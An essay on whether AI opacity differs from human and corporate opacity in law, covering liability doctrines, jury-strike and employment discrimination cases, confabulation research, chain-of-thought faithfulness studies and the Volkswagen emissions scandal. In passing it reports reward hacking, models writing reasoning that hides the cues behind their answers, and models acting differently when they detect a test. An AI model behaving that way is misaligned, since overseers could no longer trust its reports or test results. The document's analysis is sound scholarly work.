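# Whether AI opacity differs from the opacity of the humans and corporations law already governs

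## The claim that law already governs agents whose motives are hidden

In debates about regulating artificial intelligence, an agent is opaque when outsiders, and sometimes the agent itself, cannot tell its real reasons for acting. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are opaque in this sense. Their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are useful, and even the engineers often cannot tell why the model gave one answer and not another. The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) says that legal systems developed over thousands of years to manage human beings, and later companies and other artificial "legal persons", and that it is not yet clear whether the same systems will suit machines.

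The spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has made this question practical. A legislature that wants these agents to act lawfully cannot confirm by inspection that their motives are good. It could still require developers to train particular values into their models. Or it could treat the models as it treats people and firms. Employers do not know why their staff are honest, and courts rely on liability, incentives and the review of results. The hidden-motives reply favors this second option. It holds that law has always governed opaque agents by their conduct and results, so it need not specify an AI system's values.

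*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the most developed case on the other side, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should be designed to obey the law. It argues for this over building in ethical values because people disagree about whose values those should be, whereas legislatures enact statutes and courts settle what they mean. So the disagreement is often about whether law may leave an AI system's dispositions (its trained tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations) to developers and deal only with what the system does, which is a narrower question than whether AI systems should have built-in values at all.

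### The reply in premises

Written out in full, the hidden-motives reply runs:

1. Outsiders cannot read the real reasons of people or companies.
2. Law governs people and companies all the same, with tools that need evidence of conduct and results but not of motive.
3. When an AI system does harm, there is a person or company behind it whom a court can reach and sanction.
4. Sanctioning that person or company changes how the system behaves later.
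5. AI systems fail separately, as people mostly do, so courts and regulators can correct one failure before it recurs widely.
6. Therefore law can govern AI systems by their conduct and results, and need not specify their values.

Someone who says only that judges have never read minds has asserted premises 1 and 2, and is still some way from the conclusion. The main objections fall on different steps:

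- **Alien psychology** attacks premise 2. Evidence of conduct may be enough for people only because judges and jurors are people too, and know roughly which motives go with which acts.
- **Nobody to sanction** attacks premise 3.
- **Constant change** attacks premise 4. A developer may replace a model within months, so a penalty for one version may do nothing to the next. A good track record, meaning past conduct used as evidence of future conduct, may likewise belong to a system no longer in use.
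- **Copying and scale** attack premise 5. Every copy of a model runs on the same parameters, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them, and many can fail together (a correlated failure). *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) takes the worry further: law has centuries of practice with superhuman entities, namely corporations and governments, yet AI agents that dutifully obey existing rules could still do social harm, because nobody wrote those rules for actors of such speed and scale.

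Few people dispute Premise 1. A hiring committee will tell a rejected candidate that her references were unconvincing, but as *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes, it never reports what went on in its members' brains. Philosophers have built a separate argument on this fact. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues worry that critics hold automated decisions to a standard of openness that human deciders do not meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument as claiming that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decider, and rejects it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some kinds of situation. The hidden-motives reply does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because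 it requires the legal tools to work without transparency, whether or not AI is as transparent as people.

### Secrecy, complexity and natural opacity

A system can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) distinguishes three. The owner may keep the system secret, the system may be so complex that only specialists can follow it, or it may be opaque by nature because it learned its own way of deciding, which no one can explain in terms a person would understand.

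The best-known "black box" case in American courts was about secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a score from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. The judge cited the score in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could not examine how the program had reached it, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Yet the program's score for violent reoffending came from an equation that weighed a defendant's history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. An order to disclose the equation would have shown how that score was calculated. Chesterman recounts in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it, and required written warnings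 about the software's limits in future cases.

People and companies can be opaque in both of the tractable ways, through secrecy and complexity. Courts deal with secrecy by compelling documents and with complexity by hearing from experts such as accountants and engineers. Chesterman considers natural opacity new for law. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain.

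The hidden-motives reply is strong here because the human brain is naturally opaque too. No expert witness has ever examined a juror's brain and found the cause of a vote, and common-law juries do not even have to give reasons. Companies are opaque in the same way because people run them. Unlike AlphaGo, a person can explain a decision in terms that others understand, although the explanation may be a confabulation, a sincere but false account. How much natural opacity matters therefore depends on what the machine replaces. Replacing a written checklist with a model makes it harder to examine a decision, and much more so than replacing a manager's hunch does.

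### Tools that look at conduct

Most accident law does not depend on motive. Under *negligence*, people are liable for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts judge carelessness by an *objective standard*, comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. A driver who glances at her phone and hits a cyclist is liable even if she believed she was driving well. *Strict liability* does not require carelessness either. A demolition firm whose blasting damages the house next door must pay for the repairs, however careful its crew was.

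*Vicarious liability* makes one party responsible for wrongs another commits while acting for it. If a pizzeria's employee knocks down a pedestrian on a delivery, the pizzeria pays, and the pedestrian need not show that the owner did anything wrong. *Product liability* covers harm caused by defective products. If a kettle's handle comes off because of a defect and the water scalds someone, the maker is liable. When the complaint is about the product's design, American courts commonly weigh the design's risks against its usefulness.

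Two more tools belong mainly to regulators. *Outcome review* judges an agent by the results or pattern of its decisions rather than its reasons. A supervisor can compare a bank's loan refusals across neighbourhoods without interviewing its loan officers. Similarly, as Chesterman notes, regulators approve drugs based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. *Licensing* comes before any harm. A driving examiner watches a learner turn and park without asking why she wants to drive, and the authority can later revoke her licence.

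For AI, it matters that damages influence conduct only through someone who minds paying them, while a regulator who withdraws a licence stops the conduct whether or not anyone minds.

### Where law does ask about motive

Premise 2 is false as a description of all law. Whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or no crime can depend entirely on what the killer intended or knew. Lawyers call this the *mental element*, or mens rea. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, people are generally guilty only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that all of these except negligence require courts to examine the defendant's actual state of mind, and that even for negligence courts often ask what the person knew.

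This weakens the reply less than it first seems to, because criminal courts cannot read human minds either. They infer intention from outward evidence, and O'Keefe and colleagues think they could do the same with AI agents. A court might presume that a model "knows" whatever information its user gave it, and might infer its intention from its instructions and training. It might also read the chain of thought that many models write out before they answer, though this does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Or legislators could drop the mental element for AI and prohibit the act alone, such as making a false statement to obtain someone's property. These are only proposals, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to know which would work best, but they show that a rule about intention need not fail merely because the agent is opaque.

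The duty to give reasons is harder to reconcile with this claim. Judges must explain their decisions, and a failure to do so can itself be a ground of appeal. Chesterman distinguishes three problems with opaque decisions. They may be worse because nobody can check them. They may rest on forbidden grounds, such as race, which a judge may not use to lengthen a sentence even if statistics would support doing so. And some decisions are legitimate only if the reasoning is public. Reviewing outcomes deals well with bad decisions and can detect many that rest on forbidden grounds, but it cannot supply public reasoning. Tshilidzi Marwala similarly argues in *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can explain or contest it. The objection is sound for courts and public offices, but most of what AI agents do is closer to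 driving, selling and drafting, where the law seldom requires anyone to give reasons.

A third piece of counter-evidence concerns companies, the precedent on which the reply relies most. O'Keefe and colleagues list ways the law builds obedience into companies from the start, in addition to penalising misconduct afterwards. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes. Directors who deliberately break the law breach their duty to the company itself, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others. Courts can dissolve a company that offends repeatedly. The precedent thus supports some regulation of an artificial agent's makeup, namely a requirement of lawfulness, but it does not support writing a company's other values into statute.

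### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), give the fullest legal version of the hidden-motives reply in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They begin with the concern that AI will escape every rule that requires intention, since today's programs lack human-like intentions. They propose two remedies. Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge or purpose from a human, courts should hold those who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. In their view, using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's legal duty.

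Ayres and Balkin also argue that this would not be unfair, because rules that depend on a speaker's state of mind exist largely to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove something about what the defendant understood, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution will censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and would not censor itself out of fear.

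Defamation shows how the scheme would work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list someone's crimes, and it invents several. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test does not work for a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and ask whether the companies behind it chose training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its outputs and warned users. Each company's duty would depend on its role. The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* offers it in a product or service, and the *operator* starts a particular agent.

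All this assumes that human beings are, in their phrase, "always the real parties in interest", and that a court can reach them, which it often can. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea and made the airline pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the ruling as a refusal to separate the system from the company.

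The law is harder to apply in other cases. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the connection. Even when investigators find the person responsible, he may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof, meaning that he can't pay what a court would award and so isn't deterred enough by the threat of it.

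A defendant can also be known and able to pay but immune from suit. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who loses his eyesight because a warden forges an order to withhold his medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if the warden is an AI system and the state is immune, he has no one to sue.

Arbel and colleagues add that liability for humans alone would fall short even if every human were solvent and easy to find. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but never the employee. Careful owners often won't know what their agents are about to do, and watching every step would cost more than the agents are worth. They propose letting AI agents run companies that humans own, so that the agents have assets to lose. This would work only if AI agents respond to legal penalties as they respond to other obstacles, which is contested. Even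 if they don't, liability for humans alone leaves a gap. Under a negligence rule, a developer who took reasonable care owes nothing, so when a careful developer's model does something nobody could have foreseen, the victim bears the loss. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer, who might still not know what to fix.

### Four tests

Premises 2 to 5 can hold for one AI system and fail for another, so each case needs its own answers to four questions.

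1. **Does the tool need motive?** A negligence claim usually does not, while a prosecution for fraud does.
2. **Is there someone to sanction?** A court must be able to identify a person or company, have power over them, and find them able to pay.
3. **Does the sanction change later conduct?** Compensation may make the victim whole and still leave the system behaving as before.
4. **Do failures stay separate?** If one error sits in every copy, a judgment after the first injury may come too late for the rest.

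The Air Canada case easily passes the first two tests, since the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and the airline could pay the award. It does much less well on the other two. The award was a few hundred dollars, too little to force a redesign, and the chatbot could have given the same wrong answer to any other passenger who asked the same question.

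## Lawyers and employers who cannot report their own reasons

American trial lawyers can use a *peremptory challenge* to remove a few potential jurors without giving a reason, and American employers can usually reject an applicant without giving one. Neither may do so because of race, but courts enforce the two prohibitions differently. A judge who hears a complaint about a removed juror has to decide what the lawyer's real reason was. A rejected applicant can sometimes win by showing only that the employer's test screened out people of her race and had little to do with the job.

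The reply that law already deals with hidden motives relies on tools like the job applicant's, which require no evidence of motive. The juror's case shows how courts manage without such a tool. The lawyer may lie about the real reason for removing the juror, or may not know it.

### What people know about their own reasons

Passers-by at a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of the 52 participants mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

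In one of the many experiments reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. This was weak evidence of insight, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the cue could have affected.

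In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint in explaining how they found the solution, even after persistent questions. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

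Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons infer what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the cause directly. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A hospital manager who rejects an applicant for a surgeon's job for having no medical degree will report the reason correctly. She will be much less reliable when explaining why she preferred one of two well-qualified surgeons after a pleasant half-hour with each.

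These experiments do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because the two psychologists deliberately chose situations where they expected mistakes. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can say quite accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and that much of the error comes from asking them afterwards why they did something.

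Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, is a more startling case. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, ran a similar test with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

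A false explanation can evidently sound just like a true one, to the speaker as well as the listener. This is a difficulty for any rule that relies on a judge to decide whether to believe a lawyer's explanation. It doesn't follow that people's explanations are usually false, because a preference between two strangers' faces is slight and few people have a stake in it.

### Bias that the decider does not notice

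Race may be one of the causes people miss. The best-known evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the race version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Black faces share a key with unpleasant words in one round, and white faces do in another. Roughly two-thirds of people who take this version online are faster when Black faces share the key with unpleasant words, including many who say they have no racial preference.

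It is much less clear whether the score predicts behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues pooled the research in 2009 and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between scores on Black-white tests and behaviour. Oswald and colleagues (2013) estimated it at about 0.15, so scores account for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour. They also found that the test predicted behaviour no better than asking people about their attitudes. Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies of attempts to change such scores and found no sign that changing the scores changed behaviour.

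Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that a small effect matters when millions of decisions repeat it. They may well be right about hiring across a whole country, but a judge has to decide about one lawyer. They also warned that using the Implicit Association Test to diagnose individuals would produce many errors, so a judge cannot rely on it to identify a lawyer's hidden motive.

The evidence on conduct is firmer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest American companies, assigning the names at random. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies lost to this gap. The difference in treatment between otherwise comparable applications is visible even though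 the experiment cannot show whether any recruiter knew that race had mattered.

### Striking a juror

Kentucky tried James Batson, a Black man, for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor used peremptory challenges to strike all four Black people in the jury pool. When the defence objected, the judge said the parties could "strike anybody they want to". An all-white jury convicted him.

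At the time, a defendant who alleged discrimination had in practice to show that prosecutors struck Black jurors in case after case. This was outcome review of a sort, and it failed for lack of data. A defence lawyer would have had to find out the race of the jurors in many past trials, which court records often left out. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed defendants to rely on their own trial alone, and set out three stages:

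1. The defendant points to facts that suggest a racial motive, such as a pattern of strikes against Black jurors.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral explanation related to the case. It need not be good enough to disqualify the juror, but a bare denial or an assurance of good faith will not do.
3. The judge decides whether the defendant has proved *purposeful* discrimination.

Suppose a prosecutor strikes a Black woman from a jury because the woman seemed sullen, and sincerely believes that was why. Sullenness is a race-neutral reason, so the explanation passes the second stage. At the third, the judge must decide whether to believe it. Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection* reports that a federal appeals court called this the decisive question in a recent ruling. The prosecutor is telling the truth as she knows it,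 so she has a good chance of being believed. But if she would have thought a white woman with the same expression was merely tired, race decided the strike even though she did not lie.

Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted this in a separate opinion in *Batson*, where he agreed with the result but thought the remedy too weak. He wrote that prosecutors could easily produce neutral reasons and that courts were in no position to second-guess them. One prosecutor had explained a strike by saying that the juror "never cracked a smile". Marshall added that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a juror as sullen, and might lead a judge to accept that explanation. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges. The majority answered that it had no reason to think prosecutors would fail in their duty. This addressed their honesty, but not Marshall's point that they might be unaware of their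 own bias.

In a 2007 experiment, Sommers and Norton asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor choosing which of two potential jurors to strike, and varied which of the two was Black. Participants struck a juror with the same profile more often when he was Black. They seldom mentioned race when explaining their choice, and instead cited other details in the profile that might worry a prosecutor.

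Judges do catch some discrimination under *Batson*. A judge can compare the jurors a prosecutor struck with those she kept. If she struck a Black juror for doubts about the death penalty but kept white jurors with the same doubts, the judge can reject her explanation even if she sincerely believes it. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction partly because the same prosecutor had struck 41 of 42 Black potential jurors over six trials. The Alabama case that Prison Legal News describes was decided partly on a direct comparison of the struck juror's race with the defendant's. The rule therefore works best where there is a long pattern or a revealing remark, and most trials have neither. As Marshall noted, a prosecutor who faces only one or two Black jurors can often strike them without the defendant getting past the first stage.

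Some states have since stopped asking whether the lawyer meant to discriminate. Under a rule that Washington State adopted in 2018, the judge must refuse a peremptory challenge if an objective observer *could* view race as a factor in it. The rule defines this observer as someone aware that unconscious bias has kept people off juries. It presumes some explanations invalid, such as a juror's distrust of the police, because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. A lawyer can cite a juror's demeanour only if the judge or the other side noticed it too. California passed a similar law in 2020, and Arizona abolished peremptory challenges from 2022. Washington's rule will block some challenges that had nothing to do with race, but these mistakes do little harm, because the lawyer only has to accept a juror whom nobody has shown to be unfit.

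### Rejecting an applicant

Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had to pass a written test of verbal ability, and Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white ones. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this did not by itself violate the Constitution. Unequal results can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose, sometimes very strong evidence, but the plaintiff has to prove the purpose itself. The justices worried that a rule based on results alone might invalidate many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that burden poorer groups more. That worry is reasonable, but under the Court's rule, a court has no discriminatory purpose to find when officials are sincerely unaware of what moved them.

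Federal employment law has two routes for claiming discrimination. One is *disparate treatment*, in which an applicant alleges that the employer rejected her because of, for example, her race. If she lacks direct evidence, she usually goes through stages much like those in *Batson* and meets the same obstacle. Several federal appeals courts also apply the honest-belief rule, under which an employer can win if it honestly held the reason it gave, even if that reason was mistaken.

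The other route comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power's plant at Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, the company began requiring satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to a high-school diploma, for jobs in the better departments. Neither requirement had been shown to predict performance, and white workers who had met neither were doing the jobs well. Statewide, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers because the statute covered the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind them.

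Congress wrote this *disparate impact* rule into statute in 1991. It doesn't require anyone to establish what a manager was thinking. The worker first identifies a practice that causes a racial disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would work as well with less disparity.

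Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time white supervisors with no formal criteria chose a white candidate. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that workers could challenge such discretionary decisions by their results, as they already could with tests. The Court observed that policing only deliberate discrimination would leave subconscious prejudice in place.

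Disparate impact claims have their own limits. They require statistical evidence, so they are little help to someone rejected by a dentist who hires one receptionist every three years. They also require an identifiable practice, which is partly why the Supreme Court did not let about 1.5 million women sue as a group in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) over pay and promotion decisions left to thousands of local managers. Workers who win can get back pay and a change in the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but workers can still sue under the statute, which an order cannot repeal.

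American law therefore supports the hidden-motives reply only in part. *Griggs* and Washington State's jury rule work even when the decider does not know her own reasons. *Davis*, the third stage of *Batson* and most individual disparate-treatment claims do not, unless a pattern or a careless remark supplies evidence of motive. The reply's second premise is true of the rules that do not depend on motive, but legislators and courts had to create those rules. Washington adopted its rule after three decades of experience with one that required proof of motive. Courts are already testing the *Griggs* approach in cases about hiring software.

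### Whether to ask more of AI than of people

If human decision-makers are this opaque, it may seem unfair to demand that AI systems explain themselves fully. Part of that demand seems to come from people overestimating how well they understand human decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) asked people online how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm would judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, read an MRI scan or assess a video interview. People claimed to understand the human better. Another group first had to explain how the decision would be made, which tends to make people more realistic about their understanding. This group gave lower ratings for both, but the drop was larger for the human, and in some cases the gap between human and algorithm disappeared.

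*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes two follow-up experiments that suggest why. People who were told that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Listing how they differed from a radiologist made people feel they understood the radiologist less, but listing how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. Apparently people assume that other people think as they do. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar illusion about doctors in preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, and argue that the illusion makes patients reluctant to use medical AI.

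*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli and colleagues, argues that the kind of explanation we accept from a judge should also be enough for a machine. A judge gives the factors she weighed, and appeal courts seldom disturb her view of a witness's credibility, though the process behind it is hidden even from her. Her explanation takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, in which we explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. Similarly, a car insurer using a model could tell a driver that his trips at night counted against him, and that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had made 10% or less of his journeys at night. On this view, also requiring an explanation of the model's inner workings is a double standard, and possibly a harmful one. In 2018 a House of Lords committee was prepared to delay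 some uses of neural networks until they could be fully explained, which could mean keeping a less accurate human in the meantime.

Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that a machine, unlike an official, cannot be fined or disgraced. They reply that people need penalties only because they have temptations, which machines lack. That reply was reasonable for the risk-scoring programs of 2018, but it is much less convincing for language models, which developers train with rewards and which can learn to earn those rewards without doing the intended task.

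Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for the double standard. One starts from the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down because the single sensor it relied on wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash needs to know that the design depended on one sensor. It would not help her to hear that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. People choose a machine's design, can usually inspect it and can change it, so when the stakes are high they should explain the machine in terms of its design, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

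They also argue that some systems have no beliefs we could report. A neural network that detects dogs in photographs might rely on a complicated arithmetical combination of the colours of a few pixels that we have no word for. A second program can produce a simpler approximation in ordinary terms, but we cannot check that it is faithful to the network's real grounds. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such a system we can explain only the design.

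The aircraft argument is sound, but it departs little from existing law. Courts already examine designs in product liability cases, and a company that sells a decision-making system can expect them to examine its design too, whatever we require of judges. The argument about dogs and pixels goes further, because it implies that a readable explanation need not exist. It seems not to apply to language models, which regularly produce readable explanations, though those explanations may not be true.

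Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, identifies a difference that both sides had missed, which is that people tend to bind themselves to the reasons they give. A manager who says she turned someone down for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire a less experienced person next week. She will often try to be consistent, even if experience was not her real reason the first time, and this makes her explanation truer of her later decisions. The programs Peters has in mind explain a model from outside, and their explanations don't change the model. This is a good reason to value human explanations more than the psychology alone would suggest. The reason is weakest for decisions like the juror strike, which a lawyer makes quickly, on instinct, about someone she will never see again.

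*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the person it affects, whether a person or a machine makes it, so a demand for transparency based on autonomy can hold both to the same standard.

### When models give reasons

Researchers call a model's written chain of thought *faithful* if it matches what drove the answer, and a common test of this resembles the stocking experiment. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models drifted towards (A) and wrote plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint about the answer into the question and looked at cases where the model used it. Even models trained to reason at length often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative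 to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats this finding as part of an extensive body of evidence. Similarly, the students who said "Tide" almost never mentioned their cue unprompted.

Some results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint. The importance of the written reasoning also seems to depend on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning to test whether they carry through to what follows, and links the reasoning's causal role to the difficulty of the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot perform well without it. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long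 after its answer is fixed.

This resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining afterwards. On a long calculation, the text a model writes is part of the work, but on an easy question it may be closer to an explanation given afterwards, like the shopper's remarks about the quality of her stockings. Rejecting a CV or rating a juror takes few steps, so the written reasons are probably least reliable for the very decisions that discrimination law covers.

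A model is nevertheless much easier to check than a person. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that starts from the model's own explanation. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and gives her lack of management experience as the decisive reason. The tester adds management experience to the application and runs it again. If the model still rejects her, the stated reason was not decisive. The tester can also change only the name, to one more common among white applicants. If repeated enough times to allow for random variation, this comes close to answering the question a judge faces under *Batson*, which is whether the decision would have been the same had the person been of another race.

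Nobody can have a prosecutor repeat jury selection with no memory of the first time and one juror's race changed. Kline and colleagues needed tens of thousands of invented applicants to approximate this experiment on companies, and they learned little about any individual recruiter. A model can be tested this way, but the tester needs access to the version that made the decision, and the model must respond to test applications as it does to real ones. Changing a name may also leave other signs of race in place, such as a school or an address. A court or regulator could remove some of these practical obstacles by ordering companies to keep old versions of their models and give testers access.

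*Position* suggests using the same comparisons in training, so that models learn to give explanations that fit their behaviour. This would partly answer Peters's objection, because a developer may be able to train a model to act as if it were bound by what it said earlier, even though it doesn't feel bound.

The parallel between human confabulation and a model's unfaithful reasoning shows that a false account of one's own reasons cannot by itself disqualify a decider, or we would have to disqualify lawyers and employers. But it proves less than people often claim, because it does not show that law copes well with such deciders. Under *Batson* it often copes badly, and a rule that fails when prosecutors sincerely misstate their reasons would work no better on a machine. Anyone who defends light regulation of AI by pointing to opaque humans can therefore rely only on the rules that work on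 those humans.

The parallel also does not show that the two kinds of error are alike. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when other witnesses were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. Outsiders who were told about the experiments also predicted that the other witnesses would make no difference. Because people share these mistakes about themselves, a psychologist who finds one can warn judges about it in general terms, and Washington's jury rule includes such a warning. There is less reason to expect AI models to share their mistakes in this way. Hill makes a related objection to the double-standard argument, which is that human opacity is uniform while AI opacity is not.

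The two kinds of opacity can also combine. A prosecutor might strike a Black juror because a program rated him unfavourable to the prosecution, and truthfully give that as her reason. The reason is neutral on its face, and she does not know how the program arrived at the rating. A judge applying *Batson* would probably believe her and let the strike stand, even if the rating depended on the juror's race. In Washington State, the judge would instead ask whether an objective observer could see race as a factor. The defence there could offer evidence by running the program again with the same juror entered as a white man, which no one has ever been able to do with a lawyer's hunch.

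## Volkswagen: a company whose knowledge was spread across many people

Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published the results in 2014. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs, at up to about 40 times the level the official test allowed. The same models had passed that test in the laboratory. Testing the cars under both conditions exposed a difference that Volkswagen was hiding. Running a hiring model twice with one detail changed can expose a hidden difference in a similar way.

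Volkswagen had nearly 600,000 employees at the time. Outsiders could not tell which of them knew about the cheating, or whether it made sense to say that the company itself knew.

### How the cars passed the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. In the official test, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. In the *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* it signed with the US Department of Justice in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that software in its 2-litre diesels recognised this pattern. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had been unable to design a diesel that met the new American limits and would attract enough buyers.

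Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with its 3-litre engines. These clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and Audi's software injected less of it outside the test. This allowed the cars to have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services. The group sold about 585,000 cars with cheating software in the United States from 2009 to 2015, and about 11 million worldwide. The failure was deliberate, and it was correlated because every car with the same software failed in the same way.

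In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the cheating software more precise, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. It now also checked the steering, because drivers don't turn the wheel when a car is tested on rollers. Mechanics installed the new software in older cars during maintenance, and Volkswagen told the owners that it was an improvement.

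The rule against such software applies whatever the engineer's motive. Carmakers must tell the EPA about every feature that senses something like speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. Such a feature is an illegal *defeat device* if it weakens the controls in normal driving, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine from damage. But regulators lacked evidence of how the cars behaved outside the laboratory. A carmaker that knows the test in advance can build a car to pass it, and some AI models also act differently when they detect signs of a test.

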